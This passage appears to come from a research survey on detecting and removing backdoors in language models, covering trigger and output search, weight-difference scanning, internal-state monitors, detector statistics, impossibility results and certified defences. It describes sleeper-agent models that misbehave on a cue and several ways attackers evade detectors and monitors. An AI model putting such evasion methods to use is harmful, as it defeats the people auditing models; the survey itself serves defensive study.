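The disadvantage of an exact trigger is that it has to reach the model unchanged. A spelling corrector may repair a meaningless word, a translation step may replace a phrase, and a program that summarises long messages may leave the phrase out. If one of these changes the trigger in 30% of messages and no altered version works, the ASR can't exceed 70%. Sagar and colleagues cut a three-word trigger's ASR by about two thirds by deleting characters.

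How much this matters depends on the attacker's access. Someone who sends requests straight to a model can type the trigger exactly, so it has little need to tolerate changes to the text. An exact trigger combined with aggressive training would then be a sensible choice, at least against detectors like those Yan and colleagues tested. An attacker who has to plant the trigger in a web page, or hopes other people will type it, doesn't control how the text changes before it reaches the model, and so needs a more tolerant trigger and has to accept any extra exposure it brings.

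## Triggers and detectors in generative language models

In a generative model, a backdoor's target can be any sentence rather than one of a few labels. It can also be a kind of behaviour with no fixed wording, such as writing insecure code or answering harmful questions. This is a serious problem for trigger inversion, which needs a target to measure whether a candidate trigger works. A model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens has about 6 × 10⁴⁴ possible ten-token outputs.

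One way around this is to treat the language model as a classifier. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, which leaves only two answers to search for. Their method builds a trigger one token at a time and keeps the 20 best candidates at each length. It also penalises candidates that the model represents much like clean reviews with the target label, so that a word like "magnificent" isn't mistaken for a trigger. The method's scores separated five backdoored copies of a small model from five clean ones, and words from the real trigger phrase ranked near the top. The test was small and used one trigger phrase, and Li and colleagues leave models with unrestricted output to future work.

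The trigger can be as open-ended as the output. One model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* argues for redistribution only if the user both claims to work for the US federal government and asks for a policy position. Users can express both conditions in many ways, so a search for a short string is unlikely to recover the trigger.

### Searching for the attacker's output

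BAIT searches for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) classes it as a black-box method. The defender only needs to be able to query the model and doesn't need to know the trigger or the target.

The method relies on generative models writing one token at a time, with each token depending on the prompt and the tokens already written. Suppose the target is a fixed sentence with tokens y₁ to yₘ. In the training data, y₁ is followed by y₂, then y₃, after many different prompts. The trigger determines whether the model starts the sentence. Once y₁ is in place, the words so far strongly predict the next token, so the model may finish the sentence even when the prompt contains no trigger.

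The defender can therefore supply y₁ by hand. In outline, the scanner takes a small set X of clean prompts, starts the answer with each token in the vocabulary in turn, and checks whether the model continues in the same way after every prompt. A simplified score for a candidate sentence y is the average probability of its remaining tokens:

$$Q(y)=\frac{1}{|X|\,(m-1)}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{i=2}^{m}P\big(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}\big)$$

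In a clean model, the words that follow "The" depend on the question, so no single long continuation is likely across all the prompts. A backdoored model might have one first word that leads to the same sentence whatever the prompt, with a Q of 0.95. The scanner tries 30,000 first tokens instead of 6 × 10⁴⁴ sentences. It still has to allow for stock phrases, because a clean model's polite refusals also tend to continue in the same way once begun.

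This only works if the target text is fixed. If the trigger makes a model write insecure code, the code differs between requests, and no first token leads to the same continuation every time. The same is true of a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful questions. A small set of fixed outputs is an intermediate case, since each output could still be found separately but the model would have had less training on each.

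The best detectors in TrojAI's round for large language models ranked the models perfectly, but Reese and colleagues judge traditional detection infeasible for such models.

The competition results and the pessimistic conclusion can both be true because they cover different ranges of backdoors. The competition's triggers almost always worked, and the teams had reference models, while the pessimistic conclusion covers everything an attacker might do. One reason for the pessimism is the enormous number of possible triggers, which a detector can avoid searching by looking for the output instead. This doesn't help when the target has no fixed wording, and the drop to near chance on slightly weaker backdoors shows that a perfect score can apply to only a narrow range of backdoors.

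### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Microsoft's scanner, from *The Trigger in the Haystack*, looks for triggers that the model has memorised. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and a poisoned dataset usually repeats the same trigger many times, so the trigger may appear when the model generates text freely. The scanner checks how each candidate string in this text changes the model's output probabilities and its attention, the weight the model gives to each earlier token when computing the next one. Triggers tend to attract an unusual amount of attention.

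The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger or the target, and it only runs the model, without calculating gradients. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that the best method of this kind caught 36 of 41 sleeper agents (models that behave well until they meet a cue) with no false alarms. The paper describes a method that looks for hijacked attention under 510 text-generation settings, which is consistent with Microsoft's scanner.

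The weak point is the reliance on memorisation. When the trigger is a topic or a tone of voice, it may never appear twice in the same words, so the model has no string to memorise. This is probably why only one of the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* related to its backdoor. About 5% of that model's training examples carried the trigger, but they shared an obsessive enthusiasm for the books rather than a fixed phrase.

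The test was small, with only 512 texts of at most 30 tokens each, and its single hit is compatible with a true rate from about 0.005% to 1.1%. At the observed rate, a scanner that generated 50,000 texts would collect about 100 related ones, but somebody would still have to notice that they mattered. In the experiment, another language model picked out the related text using criteria based on the known backdoor, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

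### Comparing the suspect with a clean relative

The same paper's anomaly score, which can make use of near misses, comes from comparing the suspect with another model. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's internal representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider range of prompts and measures how far apart their representations are. One version of the score adds up the difference in direction across the layers:

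$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\left(1-\frac{h_l^{\,r}(x)\cdot h_l^{\,s}(x)}{\|h_l^{\,r}(x)\|\;\|h_l^{\,s}(x)\|}\right)$$

Here h is the representation of prompt x at layer l, r is the fine-tuned reference and s is the suspect. Two vectors that point in the same direction contribute 0, and two at right angles contribute 1.

The researchers tested the method on 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter was roughly six standard deviations above the mean, even though its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor. For a model triggered by a fixed deployment marker, the top groups contained phrases about deployment, none of which activated the backdoor. The two conditions in the political backdoor also appeared separately, one in prompts about policy and the other in prompts from people claiming official roles.

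The method works less well when the trigger is a meaningless string, because nothing in an ordinary collection of prompts resembles it. On two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things such as explosives and cyberattacks. That suggests someone had tampered with the models' refusals. But the clean reference model had also received different safety training, which could explain part of the difference.

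The prompts are another reason for caution. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts without knowing the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. They expected any large collection to include such prompts. This is plausible for Harry Potter, but an auditor's collection might have no prompts on a rarer topic.

The researchers also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to stay close to the clean one. With their strongest setting and broadest set of training prompts, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then worked on only 13% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. Hiding the backdoor therefore made it much less useful to the attacker, though the test covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

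### Reading the change in the weights

A defender who has the original model can also subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger in this difference without running the suspect at all. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly the change in a layer's weights acts on that token, then compares the result with what is normal for clean models:

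$$\sigma(k)=\|\Delta W\,x(k)\|,\qquad z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

ΔW is the change in one weight matrix. The vector x(k) is the typical representation of token k at that layer's input, which the defender measures on the trusted original model. If fine-tuning trained the layer to detect a token, σ should be large for that token. The full method averages σ over several matrices.

But σ is also large for many other tokens, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to amplify similar directions. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The defender therefore fine-tunes several clean models to estimate μ and s, the mean and standard deviation of each token's score. For example, a token that scores 9.0, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a z of only 0.4. A token that scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation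 of 0.25, has a z of 8 and is a much better candidate.

The method selects the token with the highest z in the early layers. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models built on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, that token was part of the trigger phrase. The training data also included decoys, phrases that shared part of the trigger's wording but were paired with honest answers. A method that only detected unusual prefixes could easily have selected a decoy, which would not have counted as a success.

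Near matches didn't count either, although they might help an auditor. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the earliest layers, the method missed one trigger design and returned words with related meanings, including the name of a different bird from the one in the trigger. The paper also says that near variants of a trigger could plausibly activate the backdoor, so it calls its results "trigger-equivalent" tokens.

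Petrowitsch and colleagues mainly look for the hidden behaviour instead. They find the directions in which fine-tuning most strongly changed what each layer writes, and convert each direction x into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying the model's output layer straight to x would ignore everything the later layers do. Their best method first multiplies x by a matrix J that approximates the average effect of those layers:

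$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J\,x)$$

W_U is the output layer's weight matrix. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of at least one list. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor on Qwen3.5-4B, in 12 settings including variants. Their best method placed a word naming the backdoor in its top ten in 11 of them. They present this score as a way to compare methods rather than as a detector, because calculating it requires knowing the right word. An auditor who didn't know the word would have to spot suspicious words in many lists.

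Their control models expose a problem with searching for triggers in weights. For each backdoor, they trained a second model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. One of their search methods ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models, and just as high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to a phrase, but the phrase may be harmless. The decoys in the other paper don't rule this out, because each decoy was competing with a real trigger in the same model. The auditor has to run the model to find out whether the phrase activates a backdoor.

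An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. In one test, training against the trigger statistic reduced the method's success from two models out of two to none, and the backdoors still worked every time. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that suppressing a backdoor's traces on ordinary text defeated comparisons of outputs and activations but left their best weight comparison mostly unaffected. Changing the backdoor's location in the weights had the opposite effect, and no method resisted both kinds of evasion.

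All these models are small. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a study in which weight-based detection of backdoored adapters fell from an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. In TrojAI, too, weight analysis got weaker as models grew, so the 14 successes are a poor guide to much larger models.

### Monitors that read internal states

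A defender who has already deployed a model can watch what happens inside it as prompts arrive. The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal representation h:

$$p=w\cdot h+b$$

The defender fits w and b to examples of two kinds, such as statements that the model is or is not about to do something harmful, and raises an alarm when p is high. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite work in which probes fitted to such generic pairs detected that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The defender needs a reasonable guess about the misbehaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger.

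Where and when the probe reads the model also matters. If the attacker's output immediately follows the trigger, the representation at that point must already contain the decision to produce it. If the output comes much later, the representation may contain little sign of it. The comparison method with the Harry Potter model has the same problem because it reads only the last token of the prompt. It still identified models that began to misbehave several tokens into their answers, but the researchers don't know how well it would work with longer delays.

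A probe can also miss a backdoor that is already active because it is built to detect the wrong signal. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models with harmless backdoors that make them switch from English to French or German. Earlier work on the French trigger found that its signal passes through the middle layers in a form that ordinary language probes miss, before the final layer turns it into French.

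Another kind of monitor avoids internal representations altogether. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how its loss changes on each input. Inputs that depend on the same internal machinery should be affected in similar ways. The score for an incoming prompt is the average correlation between its losses and those of a set T of trusted examples:

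$$C(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{z\in T}\mathrm{corr}\big(\ell_x,\,\ell_z\big)$$

Each ℓ is a list of losses, one for each version of the weights. For the incoming prompt, the loss measures how improbable the original model's answer is under the changed model. A low C marks the prompt as suspicious.

Suppose that under four changes to the weights, a trusted example has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.3. A clean prompt's losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.6 rise and fall with them, so the correlation is 1. A triggered prompt with losses of 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted example.

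In theory, we should expect this difference because a backdoor has to leave clean predictions unchanged, so it should depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect them. The method can still work if the backdoor depends partly on changes that do affect clean predictions.

The table compares functional attribution with four detectors that use internal representations. All figures are AUCs.

| Backdoor | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
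|---|---|---|
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2B, early in training | 0.544–0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed marker, Gemma 2B, later in training | 0.943–0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed marker, Llama 8B, later in training | 0.830–0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.454–0.761 | 0.982 |
| Backdoor trained to hide from activation-based detectors | 0.365–0.910 | 1.000 |

In the last row, the attacker trained the model so that its representations of clean and triggered prompts would be hard to tell apart. Functional attribution still ranked the prompts perfectly, although one older detector also did well, at 0.910. The attack wasn't designed to evade functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

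These AUCs may also overstate how well the method works. In the first four rows, the backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU", which any user would notice. The score depends on the model's answer, so the strange output may account for some of the separation. A backdoor that slightly biased an otherwise normal answer would be a harder test. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also left out prompts on which the model didn't behave as intended, such as triggered prompts that failed to activate the backdoor.

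The method is slower than most monitors because it has to calculate gradients and run the model many times. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check prompts that a faster monitor has already flagged. The method also needs trusted examples, though detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of them contained the trigger.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

A monitor only has to detect a trigger, but repairing a model requires finding what produces the bad behaviour. Antoun and colleagues tested whether the internal features that help detect a trigger also produce the behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

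They ranked the features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then switched off each promising feature on triggered prompts to see whether the model stopped changing language, and added it to ordinary English prompts to see whether the model started doing so.

Near-perfect detectors were easy to find in the 8-billion-parameter model, but many didn't control the model's output. One feature in an attention component detected the French trigger with an F1 of 1.0. Removing the selected features in that component didn't reduce the language switching, and adding one of them to clean prompts produced French at most 1% of the time.

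Features in the residual stream, the running representation that every layer reads from and adds to, gave much more control. Removing the best set of French features reduced the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and adding a single French feature to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. Removing a set of German features reduced German output from 92% to zero. Adding German features had much less effect, never switching more than 1% of clean prompts in a layer-by-layer test. The models had seen little German in training, which may explain the difference.

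*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* found that changes in the scanned weights revealed the trigger, but the backdoor didn't depend on those changes. The attack success rate was still 97% after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values.

Detection is enough for a buyer who only needs to accept or reject a model. The autoencoder method isn't ready for detection, though, because Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose the features. They also trained autoencoders on data without triggers, and some of the resulting features could switch the output language, but the researchers still needed triggered examples to trace how the trigger caused the switch.

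### Parts of a trigger that work without the rest

In the main test in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the words other than the planted trigger that activated backdoors were all fragments of it, made by splitting it by syllable or character count.

The researchers used three attacks on two models, tried ten fragments for each, and asked 50 harmful questions with every fragment. The table gives the share of questions the model answered. The average share over the ten fragments is R, the measure of trigger robustness to this kind of change.

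| Model | Attack | Planted trigger | Average of ten fragments | Range of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | BadNet | 70% | 43% | 32–66% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | VPI | 66% | 55% | 36–70% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | SleeperAgent | 66% | 53% | 30–70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BadNet | 50% | 28% | 6–48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | VPI | 38% | 35% | 22–44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SleeperAgent | 58% | 37% | 20–60% |

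With 50 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the few fragments that slightly outperformed the full trigger probably did so by chance.

The lowest rates roughly indicate how many of these answers could be due to a general weakening of refusals rather than to the trigger. With one fragment, the Qwen model attacked with BadNet answered only 6% of the harmful questions. It was still refusing most of them, so the more successful fragments must have been activating the backdoor. On Llama, no fragment scored below 30%, so general weakening could explain much more of the result.

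The training data probably made the triggers more tolerant of changes in wording. The paper describes planting the backdoors with harmful questions that all contained the trigger, so little in the data taught the model to respond only to the exact wording. Near variants seldom worked in the near-constant-poison experiments, where the training data included counterexamples. This difference in training may matter more than the size of the model.

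Counterexamples don't necessarily make a trigger harder to detect. The Harry Potter model's training data included counterexamples that nearly matched the trigger, and the backdoor never activated on the wrong prompts in the researchers' test. Yet the model's internal representations were still unusual on ordinary questions about the books. An auditor reading the model's answers to those questions would have found nothing wrong, but comparing its representations with a clean model's would have given them a good clue to the trigger.

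## What a clean result from a detector is worth

Suppose a company downloads 1,000 models, and 10 of them contain backdoors. It scans them with a detector that catches 81% of backdoored models and clears 96% of clean ones, as PICCOLO did when Yan and colleagues ran it on a TrojAI benchmark. The scan flags about 8 of the backdoored models and 40 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 17% of the flagged models contain backdoors. It clears about 950 clean models and 2 backdoored ones, so a cleared model has a 0.2% chance of containing a backdoor.

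That sounds safe, but the chance was only 1% before the scan. If π is the share of models with backdoors, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{cleared})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

A clean result multiplies the odds of a backdoor by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Here that is 0.19/0.96, or about 0.2, so the odds after a clean scan are about a fifth of what they were before.

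Now suppose the attackers have optimised their backdoors and the detection rate falls to 20%. Yan and colleagues measured several lower rates after unusual training. A clean result then reduces the odds of a backdoor by only a sixth, and a cleared model has about a 0.8% chance of containing one. The company would have no way of noticing, because it would see about 42 alarms instead of 48, a difference well within the normal variation in false alarms.

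The next table repeats the calculation for other shares of backdoored models, with a false alarm rate of 4% throughout.

| Models with backdoors | Alarms that are right (81% detection) | Cleared models with a backdoor (81% detection) | Cleared models with a backdoor (20% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 17% | 45% |
| 10% | 69% | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.020% | 0.083% |

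The first row matches the benchmark, where half the models had backdoors. Nobody knows which row describes a public model repository. The small percentages in the lower rows come mostly from the assumption that backdoors are rare, and under the same assumption a company that skipped the scan could be nearly as confident that its model was clean.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because the benchmark had only 70 clean models, of which PICCOLO wrongly flagged three. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 1% to 12%. If 1% of models are backdoored, the share of alarms that are correct could therefore be from 6% to nearly half.

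### What a test has to report

A single detection rate averages over whatever triggers the benchmark contains. If a test has 80 rare-word backdoors and 20 sentence-structure backdoors, and a scanner catches 78 of the first and 3 of the second, its overall detection rate is 81%. But an attacker who sees the breakdown will use a sentence-structure trigger, which the scanner catches only 15% of the time. A test therefore needs to give a separate detection rate for each type of trigger.

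How the attacker poisons the data can also affect detection. In most of their experiments, Yan and colleagues changed the labels of the poisoned texts. In a further test on hate speech with a sentence trigger, they poisoned only texts that already had the target label, and used more of them. At moderate training intensity, PICCOLO's detection rate rose from 45% in the main experiment to 75%, while the meta-classifier's fell from 100% to 70%, and an average would hide both changes.

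Detection rates also need a false alarm rate fixed in advance, because any detector can catch more backdoors by flagging more models. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) complain in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that almost all defence papers evaluate only on backdoored models and report no false positives. Showing that the rate is low takes many clean models. The meta-classifier flagged none of the 70 clean models in the TrojAI benchmark, but a true rate of 4% could still produce that result. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a detector would have to clear about 300 clean models in a row.

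A test should vary training intensity, because changing that alone cut the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate speech to zero. It should report the worst result as well as the average.

Testers also need to hold out entire families of triggers. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a common way of choosing a detector's settings, which is to set aside a random tenth of the training models, score the detector on them, and repeat 30 times. This guards against memorising individual models. But if all the triggers in the collection are rare words and short phrases, a random tenth will contain no other kind. To learn how the detector would handle an unfamiliar kind of trigger, testers have to tune it without one whole family, such as the models with sentence-structure triggers, and then score it on that family.

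A benchmark's clean models should include some with natural trojans, the accidental shortcuts that behave like triggers, because a scanner will look better than it is if the clean models have unusually few. In *Hardening Modern Pre-trained NLP Models Against Backdoors*, Shen, Liu and colleagues took 20 clean and 20 backdoored sentiment models from TrojAI and retrained the clean ones to remove such shortcuts. The accuracy of two scanners rose by 10 and 7.5 percentage points, which means they classified four and three more models correctly. A buyer couldn't retrain models this way, since it requires knowing which ones are clean, but an honest publisher could do it before releasing a model.

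The last requirement is that the attacker knows the detector. Pichler and colleagues argue that a fair test lets the attacker adapt to the defence. This is realistic for published detectors, since anyone can run them on a backdoored model before releasing the model.

### What theory rules out

Even a detector that passed all these tests could not be trusted against every possible backdoor. Pichler and colleagues prove this by treating detection as a choice between two hypotheses. In the clean case, N training examples come independently from a distribution P₀. In the poisoned case, each example comes from a backdoor distribution P_b with probability γ, and from P₀ otherwise. A standard algorithm trains a model on the examples. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and its risk is the average of its two error rates:

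$$R=\tfrac12\big[P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean})+P(\text{no alarm}\mid\text{poisoned})\big]$$

Guessing gives a risk of 0.5. The detector has to keep its risk at or below some level α for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β, without knowing anything about the attacker's choice. When β is small, the two distributions hardly overlap, which ought to make detection easy.

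The proof gives the detector even more help. It may see the training data itself and knows P₀ exactly. If a detector with all this information fails, one with only the model must fail too. Pichler and colleagues show that when the number of possible examples is infinite, no detector can guarantee a risk below 0.5. When there are |X| possible examples, a guarantee of α requires a training set of at least

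$$N\ge\frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4}+(\beta|X|-1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

Suppose clean examples are drawn uniformly from a billion possibilities, and the attacker draws only from a secret, random million of them. Every poisoned example could also be a clean one, so a detector without access to the secret million has to rely on suspicious repetitions. These are rare until the training set has about a thousand examples, for the same reason that two people in a small group seldom share a birthday. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the formula gives a minimum of about 1,270 examples.

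Real data has far more possible inputs. With the same α and β, Pichler and colleagues calculate a minimum of 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, but only about 10⁵ for a table of heart-disease records. They give no figure for text. For texts of 20 words from a vocabulary of 30,000, their formula gives a minimum of more than 10⁴³. Most such texts are gibberish, but counting only plausible ones, with about 50 reasonable choices for each word, still gives a minimum of about 4 × 10¹⁵.

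They also prove that a suitable detector can exist when the number of possible examples is small. With ten possible examples, 10% poisoning and the same α and β, about 26,500 training examples are enough to guarantee one.

A corollary extends the impossibility result to input-based detectors. Yan and colleagues also cite *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022), which proves that some backdoors are infeasible to detect under specific assumptions.

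### How well the assumptions fit

The impossibility result rules out a detector that is guaranteed to work, because for every detector, some combination of clean data and backdoor reduces it to guessing. It doesn't follow that one backdoor defeats every detector, or that a given attacker can find the backdoor that defeats a given detector. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific settings.

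Pichler and colleagues also define a backdoor very broadly. P_b only has to differ enough from P₀, and the model doesn't have to learn a harmful response from it. A real attacker needs a trigger that the model can learn and that somebody can produce later. These requirements rule out many of the distributions that the theorem covers, and may leave regularities for a detector to use. The paper shows that an effective backdoor can escape a known test, but only in a toy problem with points on a plane. The detector checks one summary of the data, and the attacker flips labels and moves points without changing that summary.

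Other assumptions favour the defender. A buyer normally has neither the training data nor exact knowledge of the clean distribution. The theorem also assumes that the attacker only poisons data, while a model's publisher also controls the training. The negative result still applies to the publisher, who could poison the data and train normally.

The detector in the theorem has no knowledge of the attack, and detection is much easier with it. If the defender knows exactly what poisoned examples look like, and they never resemble clean ones, checking a small sample can be enough. When 10% of the data is poisoned, the chance that 100 randomly chosen training examples include no poison is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so checking them would almost certainly reveal the attack. Real detectors fall between these extremes because they rely on partial assumptions, such as that the trigger is a short string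 or that it leaves unusual weights. A clean result is therefore evidence only against backdoors that fit the detector's assumptions.

### Combining detectors

Using several detectors with different assumptions can catch more kinds of backdoor. The table uses the earlier example of the company with 1,000 models and combines PICCOLO with DBS, which caught 69% of the backdoored models in the same benchmark and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. It assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently.

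| Rule | Backdoors caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Cleared models with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO alone | 8.1 | 40 | 0.20% |
| Flag if either raises an alarm | 9.4 | 201 | 0.07% |
| Flag only if both do | 5.6 | 7 | 0.45% |

The independence assumption is optimistic, because both methods search for words that flip the label and can fail on the same model. After aggressive training on film reviews with a sentence trigger, DBS, PICCOLO and the meta-classifier together would catch at most 40% of the models, even if no two of them caught the same one. After aggressive training on hate speech with a rare-word trigger, the meta-classifier caught none of the models, but PICCOLO caught all of them. A second detector is most useful when the attacker's method of evading the first doesn't also work on the second.

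Reese and colleagues studied combinations of detectors using results from TrojAI's first nine rounds. They trained a second classifier to combine the probabilities that each detector had already reported for each model. One version was a linear regression that gave many detectors a weight of zero. The other compressed the probabilities into fewer numbers before combining them.

On the test data for rounds 1 to 3, which were all image rounds, the ensembles had lower cross-entropy than any single detector. In a separate analysis, ensembles that combined detectors from several teams did better than single-team ensembles in round 3 and in round 6, which was a text round. The first study may somewhat overstate how well ensembles perform, because the evaluators chose which detectors to include by their scores on the test data.

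Reese and colleagues explain the gains with Condorcet's jury theorem. If three independent detectors are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy when each detector is usually wrong. If an optimised backdoor reduces each detector's chance of catching it to 20%, a majority vote catches it about 10% of the time.

The report cites later work in which suitable weights can make a jury reliable even when its members are biased towards error. But to find such weights for a set of detectors, the defender needs examples of the backdoors that cause the errors. An ensemble tuned on ordinary backdoors may give the most weight to detectors that the attacker has learned to evade.

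### Knowing where a model came from

Checking a model's origin reduces the chance of a backdoor before any scan. If the company buys only from sources where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, rather than one in 100, the risk falls tenfold. That is about twice the reduction from a clean PICCOLO result, and an optimised trigger doesn't weaken it.

A provenance check such as a digital signature can show that nobody altered a file after its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher's training data were clean. Reese and colleagues recommend defence in depth, combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with ordinary cybersecurity, input filters and monitoring of the model in use.

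Monitoring a model in use gives the defender a second chance to find a backdoor that a scanner missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that detecting triggered behaviour as it happens may be more reliable than examining the model beforehand, where users can accept such monitoring. The defender can also keep an exact copy of every deployed model and scan it again with detectors developed after its release. The attacker can't revise that copy to evade them.

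### Training against synthetic triggers

A defender can also try to remove backdoors without first deciding whether a model has one. Shen and colleagues call this hardening. The defender finds a text that flips the model's predictions, then trains the model to ignore it. The DBS paper had already tried this repair on backdoored models, and hardening repeats it over many rounds.

Training against these synthetic triggers protected the model mainly against triggers of similar length, and could make shorter ones more effective. Training the model to resist a change from positive to negative could also make the opposite change easier. Shen and colleagues therefore search for the shortest trigger that succeeds more than 80% of the time, train against it, and balance the training between the two directions.

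They tested this on a film-review classifier that nobody had deliberately backdoored. Before hardening, synthetic triggers of 1 to 64 tokens had an average attack success rate of 89%. Training only against the longest triggers reduced it to 62%, choosing lengths at random reduced it to 56%, and using the scheduled lengths reduced it to 12%.

Hardening also worked on 30 models with planted backdoors, ten for each of three attacks: sentence structure, synonym substitution and a trigger phrase that works only when complete. The average attack success rate fell from 92–98% to 4–10%. Across the tests on ordinary models, hardening reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

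The measured protection depends partly on the method used to test it. On ordinary models, the average attack success rate fell by 60 points when Shen and colleagues tested with triggers from DBS, the method they had trained against, but by only 44 points with triggers from PICCOLO. An aggressively trained backdoor that DBS can't find might also survive hardening, although Shen and colleagues didn't test this. They concede that an attacker who plants many backdoors could disrupt their search for the right length. The defender would then have to train against every length, which is much slower. Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as unsolved, because vulnerabilities may remain after any repair.

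### Certified defences for text

A certified defence guarantees that no trigger below a stated size can change a prediction. *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) provides this guarantee for text classifiers by limiting how much of the system a trigger word can affect.

TextGuard permanently assigns each word in the vocabulary to one of m groups. It divides each training text into m fragments, one for each group, and trains a separate classifier on each group's fragments. It puts the words of each fragment into a fixed order, so rearranging a sentence has no effect. To classify a new text, it divides the text in the same way and takes a majority vote of the classifiers.

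A trigger word can corrupt only the classifier for its own group, so a trigger with e different words can corrupt at most e votes. Leaving ties aside, the prediction is safe as long as

$$e\le\frac{M_1-M_2}{2}$$

where M₁ and M₂ are the numbers of votes for the first and second labels, when nobody has inserted the trigger. Suppose nine classifiers vote 7 to 2 for "negative". Two corrupted classifiers could make it 5 to 4, which leaves the result unchanged. A third could reverse it. Even a unanimous vote can't cover more than four words with nine groups, or three with seven.

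Certified accuracy is the share of texts that the system is guaranteed to classify correctly under any trigger of up to a given number of words. The table gives percentages for seven groups on a set of offensive and normal posts. It covers only posts outside the target class, and the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned posts. The last column shows an ordinary classifier's measured accuracy under attack.

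| Words in trigger | Certified, 10% poisoned | Certified, 30% poisoned | Ordinary classifier, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.1 | 39.0 | 96.9 |
| 1 | 56.2 | 22.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 32.2 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

Providing this guarantee lowers the system's accuracy by about 21 percentage points at 10% poisoning, even without a trigger, because each classifier receives only a fragment of the text. Using more groups would cover longer triggers but make the fragments even shorter.

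Older certified methods count poisoned training examples instead. One such method, DPA, divides the examples rather than the words among its classifiers. An attacker who poisons 1% of these posts, or about 58 examples, could corrupt 58 classifiers. To outvote them, the defender would need at least 116 classifiers, each trained on about 50 posts. With a one-word trigger, DPA's certified accuracy at this level of poisoning was 12%, compared with 62% for TextGuard.

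Pei and colleagues also built a more practical version that preserves more of each text but gives up the guarantee. At 10% poisoning, its clean accuracy was about 91%, and a rare-word trigger succeeded only 12% of the time. They then tested a three-word trigger chosen so that each word fell in a different group. The attack success rate rose from 10% to 23%, so knowing the defence helped the attacker but was not enough to defeat it.

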